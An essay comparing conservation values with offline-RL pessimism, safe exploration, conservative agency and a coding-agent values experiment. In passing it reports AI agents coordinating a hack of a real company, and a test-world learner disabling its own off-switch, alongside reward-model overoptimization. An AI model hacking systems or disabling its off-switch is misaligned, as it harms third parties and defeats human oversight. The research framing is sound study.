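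Exploiting, in the sense used so far, means choosing the option with the highest average result. A learner that picks an option because of one lucky result is exploiting in both senses, and it makes the mistake that pessimism prevents. Traditional people may well exploit, in the broad sense, what earlier generations learned. But we can't tell from this whether they would keep an old custom with a good record or drop it for a new one that has gone well once.

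The broad sense does fit tradition in one respect. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) contrasts learners that gain coverage of the options by exploring with offline learners that inherit their coverage from whoever made the record. Offline learners can't improve this coverage, so they use pessimism to guard against the gaps. A person who adopts her grandparents' customs is in a similar position, at least until she tries something else.

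### When copying beats pessimism

If the people who made the record chose well, a learner might do better to copy them and ignore the rewards. Rashidinejad and colleagues showed that, in a plain bandit problem, this is true when the best option makes up more than half of the record. The most common choice is then likely to be the best one, and the chance of error falls very quickly as the record grows. If the best option's share is two thirds, the imitator's chance of error is, by their formula, at most 0.3% after 100 recorded choices and below 0.001% after 200. The LCB rule's guarantee improves much more slowly, since halving its possible loss takes a record four times as long.

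When the best option makes up less than half of the record, copying can fail completely. If 60% of the record is a mediocre option and 40% is the best one, a longer record only makes the imitator more likely to choose the mediocre one. The LCB rule will find the best option once the record is long enough.

Rashidinejad and colleagues also show that imitation and exploitation are the two extremes of pessimism. With no penalty, the LCB rule picks the option with the highest average, and with an enormous one, it picks the most common choice. For the four options from the start, if we multiply their margins by less than two thirds, the learner still picks B, the exploiter's choice. Between two thirds and 18, it picks A, and above 18, it picks D, the imitator's choice.

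This helps the comparison because people hold to tradition more or less firmly. A woman who would change her way of baking after a few good results with another recipe has a small penalty, and a neighbour who would need to see hundreds has a large one. A third, who would never change, is close to pure imitation. Pessimism can describe all three by varying a single number, the size of the penalty, while exploitation describes only someone who doesn't care how many results there are.

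No single size of penalty is best for every plain bandit problem, because the learner would need to know in advance whether the record came from experts. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that in problems with at least two kinds of situation, such as treating different kinds of patient, the LCB rule achieves the best possible rate of improvement whether or not the record came from experts. Copying loses its large advantage in these problems because the record may never show the best choice for some situations, and the resulting errors shrink only in inverse proportion to the length of the record, even for someone imitating experts. Ordinary life contains many kinds of situation, so someone who wanted to learn from tradition without knowing how wise their ancestors were would have good reason to prefer pessimism to plain copying.

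### Is there anything special about caution?

The guarantees for pessimism depend on how we compare problems, so they may not show that caution is simply the rational way to learn from the past. Suppose a record has 400 trials of one option and four of another, and the true averages differ by 0.2, but we don't know which is higher. A learner that always takes the well-tried option loses 0.2 if that option is worse, and the same is true of a learner that always takes the rarely tried one, so the two tie if we judge them only by their worst case.

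Real pessimistic and optimistic algorithms also use the averages, but four trials provide little evidence, so the symmetry largely remains. Caution has no advantage unless we have some reason to think that well-tried options are better, or that good performance matters more when the best option has been tried often.

Records usually do give us such a reason. Most people choose what they believe will turn out well, so good options tend to collect more trials than bad ones. Rashidinejad and colleagues build this into their standard of comparison by requiring a learner to do better when the best option makes up a larger share of the record. By that standard, the LCB rule is optimal up to a minor factor in plain bandit problems where the best option's share may be half or less.

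If the people who made the record tried every option equally often, all the margins are equal and subtracting them doesn't change the ranking, so the pessimist and the exploiter make the same choice. If those people avoided a good option out of superstition or because a ruler banned it, pessimism preserves their mistake. The case for pessimism therefore rests partly on trust in one's predecessors, which brings it closer to tradition. But the margins depend only on how many times each option was tried, so a learner can follow the rule without any respect for the people who tried them.

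### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimistic learners can perform well even when trained on wrong rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained such learners on records of a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward quickly without falling over. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1, so that good hopping counted as bad. The trained agents often hopped much better than the robot in the records, and better than agents that imitated it. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this. In a few cases, they outperformed agents trained on the true rewards.

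Li and colleagues explain this with a simpler problem in which an agent has to reach a key and avoid lava. A recording ended at once if the agent touched the lava, and when time ran out if it wandered about, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic learner assigns the lowest value to whatever the recordings don't cover. So even if every recorded step is worth zero, with no penalty for touching lava, the learner does best to head for the key, where it never runs out of recorded experience.

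An imitator failed at the same task. Each step towards the lava is in the record, so a learner that copies recorded steps can end up in the lava. A pessimistic learner avoids those steps because it looks ahead to where the recordings end. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within recorded experience over the long run a "survival instinct". They prove that this tendency leads to nearly optimal behaviour if the learner is pessimistic enough and the record is biased in the right way, for example because bad attempts end early.

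This is the closest resemblance to conservation in the literature on pessimism. People can benefit from following long-lasting customs without knowing what the customs are for. Those whose customs soon killed them left few descendants to continue the customs, much as the recordings stop at the lava. The result also distinguishes pessimism from exploitation. An exploiter acting on the reversed rewards would try to make the robot fall, whereas a sufficiently pessimistic agent can ignore those rewards because the recordings contain so little falling.

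The other experiments show that the effect depends on what ends a recording. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, using five algorithms and many sets of recordings. In one group of tasks, a simulated animal called a half-cheetah runs for exactly 1,000 steps however badly it moves. Agents trained on wrong rewards in these tasks usually did no better than the recorded behaviour. The effect also isn't common to all cautious algorithms. With wrong rewards, conservative Q-learning failed almost entirely on recordings of a two-legged walking robot, except on those from an expert.

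Human customs can also resemble the half-cheetah records, because a custom that harms people slowly doesn't end the record. People smoked tobacco for centuries, and a learner that avoided only what was missing from the record would have had no reason to stop. It would have had no reason to stop eating poorly processed manioc either. That a custom has lasted is better evidence that it won't destroy a community soon than that it is good for anyone.

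More varied records could also make matters worse. Some records of the hopping and walking robots mixed many different ways of moving. Agents trained on these needed better rewards to perform well, because there were more ways to stay within the data and not all of them were good. Similarly, "do as people have always done" gives clearer guidance in a village with one way of life than in a large city with hundreds. A city-dweller who wanted to follow precedent would still need another standard for choosing among precedents.

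Li and colleagues also warn that the bias in a record can work against what the user wants, and then even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour. Pessimism therefore makes a learner depend heavily on its predecessors, whether those predecessors behaved well or badly. Li and colleagues used this dependence by deleting every unsafe step from the records of a set of safety tasks and training ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. The results were comparable to those of the best specialised safety methods, except on tasks that involved moving in circles, where the agents often broke the safety limits.

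### Pessimism in language models

Developers of large language models face a version of the same problem. They often train a second model, called a reward model, on a fixed set of human judgments of answers, and use its scores to improve the language model. The scores are most reliable for answers like those that people judged, so training the language model to get the highest score can lead it to give unusual answers that the reward model overrates. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour, which has much the same effect as a penalty on untried options.

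The trade-off is easiest to see in best-of-*N* sampling, in which a language model writes *N* answers and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Suppose 99% of answers have quality spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% are worthless but contain an oddity that makes the reward model give them a perfect score of 1.

| Answers sampled | Average quality of the answer returned |
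|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.01 |

Sampling ten answers helps because it usually finds a good ordinary one. With 500, at least one is almost certain to be worthless and overrated, and the system returns it. The system imitates when it samples one answer, as the language model usually does, but exploits the reward model's scores when it samples a great many. Sampling a moderate number is therefore a rough form of pessimism, although it doesn't identify which answers are suspect.

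A more exact method would subtract a margin from each score. If the reward model was trained on few examples like the odd answers and their margin is 0.3, their adjusted score is 0.7. Ordinary answers, with a margin of 0.05, can have adjusted scores up to 0.85. The best of 100 is then nearly always an ordinary answer, and its average quality rises from 0.33 to about 0.89.

In practice, the margins are hard to know, since a reward model can be confident and wrong. Developers can use rarity as a substitute and penalise answers that the original model would seldom give. But the correct solution to a hard mathematics problem may be rarer than a popular mistake, and a strong penalty would then favour the mistake. An imitator fails in the same way when the best option makes up too small a share of the record it learns from.

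A language model with a strong penalty of this kind would probably sound conventional. That wouldn't show that it held conservation values, because the penalty could make it repeat conventional praise of adventure as readily as conventional praise of order.

### How well does distrust of the untried match conservation?

Pessimism fits some human caution better than exploitation does, including the caution of the average player in the restless bandit and perhaps of the conservative students in BeanFest. It also suits decisions that people can't easily repeat, such as whom to marry or which country to raise a family in. A person making such a decision has to rely mostly on other people's experience, so she is in a similar position to an offline learner.

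But most customs are easy to reverse. A family can try a different Christmas dinner and return to the old one next year, and a learner that can go back like this has little need for pessimism. The family could also ask someone who has tried the new dish, just as some pessimistic agents defer to a mentor when they are unsure. If people protect small, reversible customs as firmly as large, irreversible ones, distrust of the untried is a poor explanation of why they protect them.

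More evidence should also reduce pessimism, at least when the learner counts trials. In the four-option example, the pessimist prefers A to B because B has only 25 trials. After 20 more trials of B with the same average, B's score passes A's and the pessimist switches. Some people with strong security values may behave like this, for instance by refusing a new medicine until millions of others have taken it. But the man who keeps his family's funeral rites doesn't switch after attending several other ceremonies. Conservative Q-learning with a fixed penalty could reproduce his persistence, but the penalty would then no longer reflect his uncertainty.

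The three conservation values also fit pessimism to different degrees. Security fits fairly well when the danger is unknown, but less well when someone knows the odds, as the woman who kept her savings in the bank did. Tradition is closer to extreme pessimism, where the penalty for uncertainty is so large that only past practice counts. Conformity hardly fits at all, because the penalty depends on how many results the record contains, not on whether an action would upset others.

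Finally, a pessimistic agent is cautious only to protect its reward. Like the gambler who would pay to learn an unknown machine's payout, it would give up some reward for information that might improve its choice, and would then pick the best option, however new. Researchers could test whether people are cautious for the same reason by offering them reliable information about an unfamiliar way of doing something they care about. People who keep to the old way because they are unsure about the new one should want the information and sometimes change their minds. People who value the old way for its own sake might not want the information, or might read it with interest and still not change.

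## Is safe exploration a closer match for security?

An offline learner never has to try anything, but people usually do, and some of the things they could try would harm them permanently. A machine that learns by trial has the same problem, because it may wreck itself or injure someone before it learns better. Safe exploration is the part of reinforcement learning concerned with preventing this.

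Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most exploration methods assume an agent can always get from any situation to any other, so that it can eventually undo every mistake. But a model helicopter that has crashed can't take off again. People learning to fly one therefore lift it just off the ground and put it down again several times before going any higher. The problem now reaches beyond simulators and laboratory robots. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a real company, over several days.

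Whether safe exploration resembles the value of security depends largely on how an agent responds when a dangerous action offers a large reward. If a large enough reward can make it accept any danger, safety is just another part of the reward, as it was when we counted losing the rent money as −2. If no reward is large enough, the agent behaves more like someone trying to avoid a threat.

### A limit on harm

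The standard model of a learner whose actions bring rewards and change its situation is a Markov decision process. In a *constrained* Markov decision process, actions also have costs, which engineers count separately from the reward. The engineers set a limit on the expected total cost, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest reward within that limit.

Suppose a robot delivers medicines around a hospital. It earns 10 points for a trip by the short corridor and 6 for a trip by the long one. It bumps into someone on 4 in every 1,000 trips by the short corridor, and never in the long one. If the hospital allows an average of 1 collision per 1,000 trips, the robot should take the short corridor on a quarter of its trips, chosen at random, for an average of 7 points per trip. If the short trips become worth 18 points, that fraction should stay the same, because the limit on collisions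 doesn't depend on the reward.

Mathematicians often solve such problems by replacing the limit with a price, called a Lagrange multiplier and written *λ*. The robot then maximises

reward − *λ* × number of collisions

With a penalty of 1,000 points per collision, a short trip is worth 10 − 0.004 × 1,000 = 6, the same as a long one. The robot is then indifferent between the corridors, so the mixture that just meets the limit is as good as any other. It would always take the short corridor if the penalty were lower, and never if it were higher. The multiplier also measures how much the hospital would gain from loosening the limit. Allowing one more collision per 1,000 trips would let the robot make 250 more short trips, each worth 4 extra points, for a gain of 1,000.

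The limit and the fixed penalty lead to the same behaviour only until circumstances change. When the short trip is worth 18, a robot with a fixed collision penalty of 1,000 values it at 14, takes it every time, and causes four times as many collisions as the hospital allows. The penalty would have to rise to 3,000 to keep the robot within the limit. Similarly, a person who puts a fixed price on danger will accept any danger if she is paid enough, whereas a person with a limit raises her price as the offer rises.

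A limit also explains how a robot can have enough safety. If the hospital allowed 5 collisions per 1,000 trips and the short corridor had a rate of 4, the robot could take the corridor every time, and the value of avoiding one more collision would be zero. If the corridor then got busier and its rate rose to 10, the robot could use it for only half its trips. The value of avoiding one more collision would jump to 400, even though the limit and the rewards hadn't changed.

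This may help explain Schwartz's observation that people give security more importance when they have less of it. If the importance they report is something like the price, it should be low while they are comfortably safe and rise when danger uses up the margin. The match isn't perfect, though, because more danger can also lower the price. If the collision rate doubled again to 20, the price would fall to 200, because each permitted collision would allow fewer quick trips.

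The robot also gets no reward for having fewer collisions than the limit allows, so it will use its whole allowance if doing so increases its reward at all. Someone who values security would usually prefer less risk, even when her current risk is acceptable to her.

### Working outwards from what is safe

The hospital calculation assumed that the robot knew the collision rates. A robot that had to discover them by driving around might break the limit while it learned. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) proposes the SafeOpt algorithm for learners that don't know in advance which options are safe. One of its applications is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured patients, where the best setting is unknown and a bad one could hurt the patient.

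SafeOpt needs a threshold that no result should fall below, at least one option that engineers already know is safe, and a limit on how much results can differ between similar options. Suppose a clinic scores each setting by how well the patient responds, considers any score below 3 unsafe, and knows that the score changes by at most 1 point from one setting to the next. If setting 2 has scored 5, every setting up to 4 must be safe, because the score can't fall below 3 in two steps. The clinic tries setting 4, gets a 6, and now knows that every setting up to 7 is safe.

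Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt determines which options are safe from a lower confidence bound, the same kind of cautious estimate a pessimist uses. It narrows the safe options to those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, then tries the one whose value is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every option SafeOpt tries is above the threshold, and it eventually finds one almost as good as the best it could safely reach.

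That may not be the best option overall. Suppose settings 8 to 10 are painful but setting 15 would help the patient more than any other. SafeOpt will never reach setting 15, however large the benefit, because it would have to try the painful settings before it could certify anything beyond them as safe. It never trades safety for reward, although in this version the safety threshold applies to the reward itself. Engineers have since extended the method to handle safety limits that are separate from the reward.

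SafeOpt limits itself to options that are likely to be safe, then chooses among them for what it can learn. It therefore doesn't fit naturally on a single scale from exploiting to exploring, and neither do many careful people. A woman who is nervous about travel might first go abroad with a friend, then go back alone, then try the country next door. She chooses trips that will teach her something, but only from those she is already fairly sure will be safe. She may end up seeing more of the world than someone who is less nervous but never thinks of travelling.

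In Daniel and colleagues' study, Australians' openness recovered during the pandemic while their conservation values stayed high. This may be a human form of safe exploration, in which people kept a stricter limit on danger but became curious again about whatever fell within it.

### Keeping a way back

In a bandit problem, trying one option doesn't affect which others are available, but an agent that steps down a cliff may be unable to climb back up, even if the ground at the bottom is safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore extends SafeOpt to agents that move around, such as a rover exploring unknown terrain, and requires that they be able to get back.

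The requirement comes from Moldovan and Abbeel, who call an agent's exploration safe at level *δ* if, whenever someone calls it home, it has at least a probability *δ* of getting there. Their method first works out the best way home from every place the agent might be. It then looks for the most informative route that keeps the chance of return at or above *δ*. This second step is a constrained Markov decision process, like the hospital robot's.

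The agent has to calculate its chance of return over everything it believes might be true, because planning with averages can be disastrous. Suppose a gate on the way home either always opens or never opens, and the agent considers the two equally likely. If it planned as though the gate opened half the time, it would expect to get through after a few tries, when it actually has a 50% chance of never getting home.

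Moldovan and Abbeel tested their method on a simulated rover in a real area of Mars, two kilometres by one. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. It had 15,000 moves. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed at different safety levels.

| Required chance of getting home | Uncertainty removed |
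|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with averages did as badly, even with a safety requirement of 0.98. Some caution therefore made more learning possible, but too much limited exploration, and a requirement of complete certainty prevented it entirely.

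The rover will not go below its required chance of return, however interesting the possible discovery. An engineer weighs safety against knowledge earlier, when choosing whether to set that requirement at 0.98 or 0.70.

Many cautious people seem to consider whether they could reverse a decision. A teacher who wants to become an actor might take a year's unpaid leave instead of resigning, and a couple might rent in a new city before selling their house. This also fits security better than tradition, because Moldovan and Abbeel's rule would allow an easily reversed change such as a new Christmas dinner, even though it breaks with tradition.

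But the rule ignores anything that happens between leaving home and coming back. A burglary in an insured house and a broken leg that heals are both reversible in this sense, yet people who value security want to avoid them. To cover such events, engineers would also have to add a limit on harm.

### Searching above a red line

Schwartz's values aside, do people explore in this way? Schulz, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization and Search in Risky Environments*, gave 61 people an online bandit task with 21 options in a row, in which neighbouring options paid similar amounts. In each of nine rounds, players saw the payoff of one safe option and then made up to ten choices. If a payoff fell below a red line, the player lost that payoff and the round ended. Between 55% and 80% of the options were below the line, depending on the player's group.

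The researchers used SafeOpt's calculations to classify the options at each point in the game. The odds that a player chose an option were about 2.3 times as high if it was safe, and about 2.3 times as high again if it might also be the best. The odds were about a third lower if trying the option might enlarge the safe set. The players therefore stayed within the safe set, as SafeOpt does, but did little to enlarge it.

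In a second experiment, 62 players searched a grid of 121 squares. Each played five rounds that ended if a payoff fell below 50 and five without this threshold. Safety had the strongest effect on players' choices. It multiplied the odds of choosing an option by about 6, compared with about 3 for options that might be the best and only 1.1 for those that might enlarge the safe set. Safety mattered less in the rounds without the threshold. Players also scored better in the rounds with the threshold, apparently because they searched too widely without it.

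Schulz and colleagues then compared four rules for predicting individual choices: optimism, pessimism, favouring the option most likely to beat the best result so far, and favouring the option most likely to stay above the line. The last rule predicted choices best in the risky rounds of both experiments.

This rule and pessimism can lead to different choices. Suppose the line is at 50, and a player expects 60 from one square, give or take 5, and 80 from another, give or take 20. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the first square has a 98% chance of staying above the line and the second has a 93% chance, so a player following the rule picks the first. A pessimist who subtracts the uncertainty gets 55 for the first and 60 for the second, and picks the second because its higher expected reward outweighs its greater uncertainty. The rule, which fitted the players best, depends only on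 the danger of falling below the line. That fit is some evidence for comparing security with a limit on danger instead of with pessimism.

The experiments are weaker evidence that people treat safety as something separate from reward. Falling below the line ended a player's round, so someone who wanted only money had good reason to stay above it, as in the ruin game. Rounds were also short, which left little time to benefit from a larger safe set. However, players in the second experiment seem to have been more cautious than even the best-fitting rule predicts. Simulated players who followed that rule explored more than the real players, so they scored lower on the second choice but slightly higher by the ninth.

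Schulz and colleagues also did not measure anyone's values. Their second task would suit a study of values, because it includes rounds with and without danger. If people high in security are exploiters, they should explore less in both kinds of round. If they are pessimists, they should avoid uncertain squares in both. If they are safe explorers, they should differ from other people only in the dangerous rounds, where a bad result ends the round.

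### Asking a mentor

Another way to avoid disaster is to ask someone with more experience. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an idealised agent that can hand over its decisions to a mentor, either a person or a policy that engineers know is safe.

The agent gives a probability to each of many hypotheses about how the world works, and updates these probabilities as it learns. It selects hypotheses, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a set level, *β*. With four hypotheses at 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and *β* at 0.95, it selects the first three. It rates each plan by how well the plan would do under whichever of these three is worst for it, and chooses the plan with the best rating.

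An agent like this would hardly ever try anything new on its own, so it needs a rule for when to ask for help. At each step it randomly draws one hypothesis about the world and one about how the mentor behaves, weighted by their probabilities, and calculates the reward the mentor would get if both were true. If that reward exceeds the rating of the agent's own best plan by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every plan has a worst case of zero. Worst cases tend to be bad in unfamiliar situations, so the agent tends to ask for help there.

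Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor would, and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. Instead of simply copying the mentor, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any particular event, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. The proof relies on an odd hypothesis, that the world works exactly as it does until the event happens, after which all rewards stop forever. Until the event happens, this hypothesis predicts everything as well as the truth does, so no evidence can favour the truth over it. If *β* is high enough, the agent always considers this hypothesis, and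 any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero.

The probability that the agent respects precedent in this way is at least

1 − (1 − *β*) / (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the probability the agent gave to the true hypothesis at the start, and *c* is how probable it considered the odd hypothesis relative to the true one. If *c* × *w* is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires a *β* of 0.99999.

At that level, the agent can't trade safety for reward. A plan that would get a high reward under every other hypothesis still scores zero if it would cause something unprecedented. But the agent is equally unwilling to cause good things for the first time. The guarantee covers the first cure for a disease as well as the first explosion, unless the mentor takes the decisive step. A person who values security would have no reason to withhold a cure just because it was the first. The agent therefore models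 respect for precedent better than concern for safety, which perhaps puts it closer to tradition than to security.

The result also requires strong assumptions. The agent's hypotheses must include the truth about the world and about the mentor, and its real rewards must never fall to zero. A computation that isn't too complex must be able to recognise the event. Avoiding catastrophe also depends on having a mentor who wouldn't cause one. The guarantee that the agent will match its mentor applies only in the long run, and nobody could run the agent except with very simple sets of hypotheses.

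Even so, the proposal reflects, as the other methods do not, that beginners avoid danger mostly by relying on others. A new climber lets her instructor choose the routes, then gradually chooses more of them herself. But if conservation consisted only of deferring to others, these values should fade as people gain experience, and in the German samples they grew.

### Leaving other things possible

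Engineers may not be able to list everything a robot should avoid damaging. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) suggests penalising an agent for changing what it could achieve if it had other goals. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer do anything that requires an intact vase, so it is penalised even if nobody thought to mention vases. The designers can then correct the robot's goal later without finding that it has already ruined what they really wanted.

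At each step the agent compares acting with doing nothing, using a set of extra goals that can be random. Its reward becomes

reward − *λ* × (total change in what it could achieve) / (total it could achieve after doing nothing)

Suppose that after doing nothing, the robot could achieve 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 on three extra goals, a total of 2.0. If it shoves a crate into a corner, it could achieve only 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The total change is 1.0, or half of the original total. With *λ* at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues mostly used, the penalty is about a third of a point, and the robot will shove the crate if doing so earns more reward than that.

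This method therefore penalizes damage at a fixed rate, so a large enough reward can outweigh any amount of damage. In most of the tests, the robot earned 1 point for reaching its destination, which ended the game and made every other goal impossible. The full penalty then applied, leaving a score of 1 − *λ*. When *λ* was above 1, the robot never finished its task.

Turner and colleagues tried the method in five small simulated worlds. The full version, which looked several steps ahead, behaved as they wanted in all five. An ordinary learner failed in three. It pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. Random goals worked surprisingly well, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects.

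The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise a robot could benefit from disabling its off-switch, since it can achieve more if it stays on. But someone who values security usually welcomes things that let her do more, such as a second income or a spare room.

One of the failed variants is closer to human conservation than the version that worked. It compared the world with how things stood at the start, instead of with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. In one test, the robot was supposed to leave alone a pallet that was already moving towards a person, but this variant blocked it. Turner and colleagues count this as a perverse incentive, because a robot that treats its starting state as normal will interfere with changes that people want. But people who rank societal security high also care about changes they didn't cause. They vote against them,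 join neighbourhood watches, and call the police. The successful version limits the robot's own effects but doesn't try to keep the world stable.

### Whose limits?

Safe exploration resembles security more closely than exploitation does, and in some ways more closely than pessimism does. It allows that someone can have enough safety, and that she can refuse danger however large the reward. It also separates how much danger she accepts from how curious she is about everything else.

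That separation can fit with Schwartz's circle, where security is opposite stimulation and self-direction. People could be high in both caution and curiosity, but a tight limit on danger leaves fewer new things to try, so cautious people would still tend to explore less overall. Someone who badly wanted new experiences would also find the limit frustrating. We would expect caution and curiosity to conflict most where new things are dangerous, and much less in a library. Schwartz's theory predicts a conflict even in a library if the books challenge settled ideas, because conformity and tradition are on the same side of the circle as security and don't depend on danger.

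Safe exploration resembles security least in where its limits come from. Someone other than the agent decides how many collisions are acceptable, where the red line goes and how sure the rover must be of getting home. A stricter limit leaves a robot with fewer policies to choose from, but doesn't make it more worried about collisions, and the robot wouldn't object if an engineer removed the limit.

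Children are sometimes in a similar position. A girl whose parents forbid her to swim in the river may stay on the bank without thinking the river is dangerous. Later she might decide that her parents were too strict, or read about a drowning and become more frightened of the river than they were. The Finnish pupils rated security as more important the day after September 11 without anyone having reset a limit for them.

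Engineers could build a machine that tightened its own limit when it detected danger, but they would have to specify what counts as danger and how strongly the machine should respond. That specification would contain most of what distinguishes people high in security from other people, and safe exploration methods apply only once it is complete.

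## What happens when an AI agent is told to hold conservation values?

The coding-agent experiment by Liang and colleagues comes closest to testing the comparison directly on a machine. They wrote a short statement for each of Schwartz's four groups of values, added one statement at a time to an AI agent's instructions, and recorded how the agent tried to improve its own programs. Agents given the conservation statement tried fewer new methods than agents given the openness statement and usually scored lower. How much this supports the comparison depends heavily on how the statement defined conservation, because the agents were following instructions.

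### Fifteen rounds of improvement

The agent ran on Claude Opus 5, a large language model made by Anthropic. It had six tasks: solving a fishing puzzle from ALE-Bench (a benchmark of programming-contest problems), packing circles into a square, matching product records, finding formulas that fit data (symbolic regression), playing the number game 2048, and playing a hard version of Tetris. For each task, the agent wrote a program, called a solver, and then tried to improve it.

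A run had 15 rounds of up to half an hour each. The agent started every round with no memory except its saved code and notes. It chose the one change that most advanced its values, tested the change and saved the result. Afterwards, Liang and colleagues scored each solver on cases the agent hadn't seen. They did ten runs of every task with each statement, and ten with each of two controls. For one control, they told the agent in a single sentence that it had no inherent values. For the other, they gave it a placebo about as long as the real statements, on topics such as birdsong and the smell of rain.

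The paper compares two sets of runs using a statistic called Cliff's delta. The statistic pairs each of the ten openness runs with each of the ten conservation runs, which makes 100 pairs. Delta is the share of pairs in which the openness run scores higher minus the share in which it scores lower. If the openness run scores higher in 86 pairs and lower in 14, delta is 0.72. Delta ranges from −1 to 1 and does not reflect the size of the differences.

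| Task | Openness against no values | Conservation against no values | Openness against conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | +0.60* | −0.64* | +1.00* |
| Circle packing | +0.60* | −0.24 | +0.72* |
| Product matching | +0.28 | −0.58 | +0.60* |
| 2048 | −0.10 | −0.46 | −0.02 |
| Symbolic regression | +0.50 | +0.34 | +0.30 |
| Tetris | +0.38 | −0.14 | +0.54* |
| All tasks | +0.38* | −0.27* | +0.58* |

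A star marks a difference in average score so large that randomly shuffling the runs' labels would produce one as large less than 5% of the time (*p* < 0.05). For the pooled contrast between openness and conservation, *p* is below 0.001. A delta of 0.58 means that, with scores on a common scale, a randomly chosen openness run scores higher than a randomly chosen conservation run about 79% of the time.

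The evidence that conservation values do worse than no values is weaker. The pooled difference is significant (*p* = 0.003), but ALE-Bench is the only individual task with a clear difference. Conservation also scored worse on four of the other five tasks, but better on symbolic regression. Liang and colleagues compared five sets of instructions with the no-values control on six tasks, without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Among 30 comparisons, we'd expect one or two to be marked significant by chance. One of the results marked significant was the placebo scoring worse than no values on 2048.

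In the game 2048 and in symbolic regression, the openness and conservation groups didn't differ significantly. Freedom to redesign the solver seems to matter. When Liang and colleagues gave the agents a fixed search engine for 2048 and let them adjust only its settings, the spread between the value groups' average scores fell from 1.81 standard deviations to 0.70.

### What the agents built

The contrast was sharpest in the fishing puzzle. The solver has two seconds to draw a shape using only horizontal and vertical lines. The shape should enclose as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible without exceeding a maximum perimeter.

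| Instructions | Average score | Average lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 1,771 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 835 |
| No values | 550,220 | 949 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 869 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 1,056 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 395 |

The openness average is slightly above the score of the person who won the original contest (566,997). Conservation is 7% below no values.

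All ten conservation solvers built their shape from intervals, one for each column of a grid. This method is quick, but it rules out shapes that double back, such as a C. All ten openness solvers could search connected regions of any shape. Where agents with the same values used different methods, those that had abandoned the column method scored higher on average. The conservation agents seem to have spent their rounds refining a design that couldn't get much better.

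In circle packing, the openness and conservation solvers often used the same method for the final adjustments. But most openness solvers also kept a population of candidate packings or combined parts of different ones, which no conservation solver did.

Other language models read the code and notes from these two tasks and labelled each round of substantial work as exploration, exploitation or both. Openness runs had a larger share of exploration and adopted more methods, mostly early on. Because these agents had been told to prefer bold changes, the result is a useful check that they followed instructions, but we learn little about values from it.

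Conservation agents wrote shorter solvers than openness agents on every task, and the reviewing models rated their code easier to maintain on average. They also ran the scorer more often than agents with no values on all six tasks, but the difference was large only in the fishing puzzle (50 times per run against 31) and product matching (35 against 27). This repeated measuring fits a pessimistic agent, whose margin shrinks with every trial, better than an exploiting one.

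The gap between openness and conservation also depended on the model. On Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model, the openness statement averaged 478,869 in the fishing puzzle and the conservation statement 393,062, a wider gap than on Opus. On Haiku, which is cheaper still, the gap disappeared. Haiku's scores hardly rose over the 15 rounds with either statement, so the most likely explanation is that it couldn't turn a bold idea into a working solver.

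### What the conservation statement leaves out

The conservation statement has three parts. When the task leaves a choice open, the agent should take the smallest and best-verified step and reuse a proven approach instead of trying a new one. It should put correctness and durability above reach, preferring "a narrow solution you have proven and hardened" to a broader one it hasn't proven. Once it has solved a problem, it should "bank it and stop".

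Preferring the proven narrow solution to the unproven broad one is closer to pessimism than to exploitation, like choosing A over B in the table of four options. The third part fits neither rule, since exploiters and pessimists both keep going while they can get more reward. It is more like having enough safety. The instruction to take the change that raises the measured score is in the self-enhancement statement, so self-enhancement, at least in this wording, seems closer to exploitation than conservation does.

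The openness statement also goes beyond exploration. It ranks a solver the agent has reshaped above a settled one "of equal score". A learner that explores only to score higher later would have no preference between the two if neither left it better placed for the next round. The statement prefers the reshaped solver even then, so Liang and colleagues have included some of the appetite for change that Schwartz describes.

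The conservation statement has nothing about custom, other people or punishment. It gives the agent no reason to follow a house style to please colleagues, or to keep a method because the project's founders chose it. The closest thing to a social norm is in the self-transcendence statement, under which the agent should take no more than its share of a shared machine "even when nothing enforces it". Every agent also had the same list of unbreakable rules, such as never weakening a test to pass it, so the experiment doesn't show whether conservation values make an agent more obedient.

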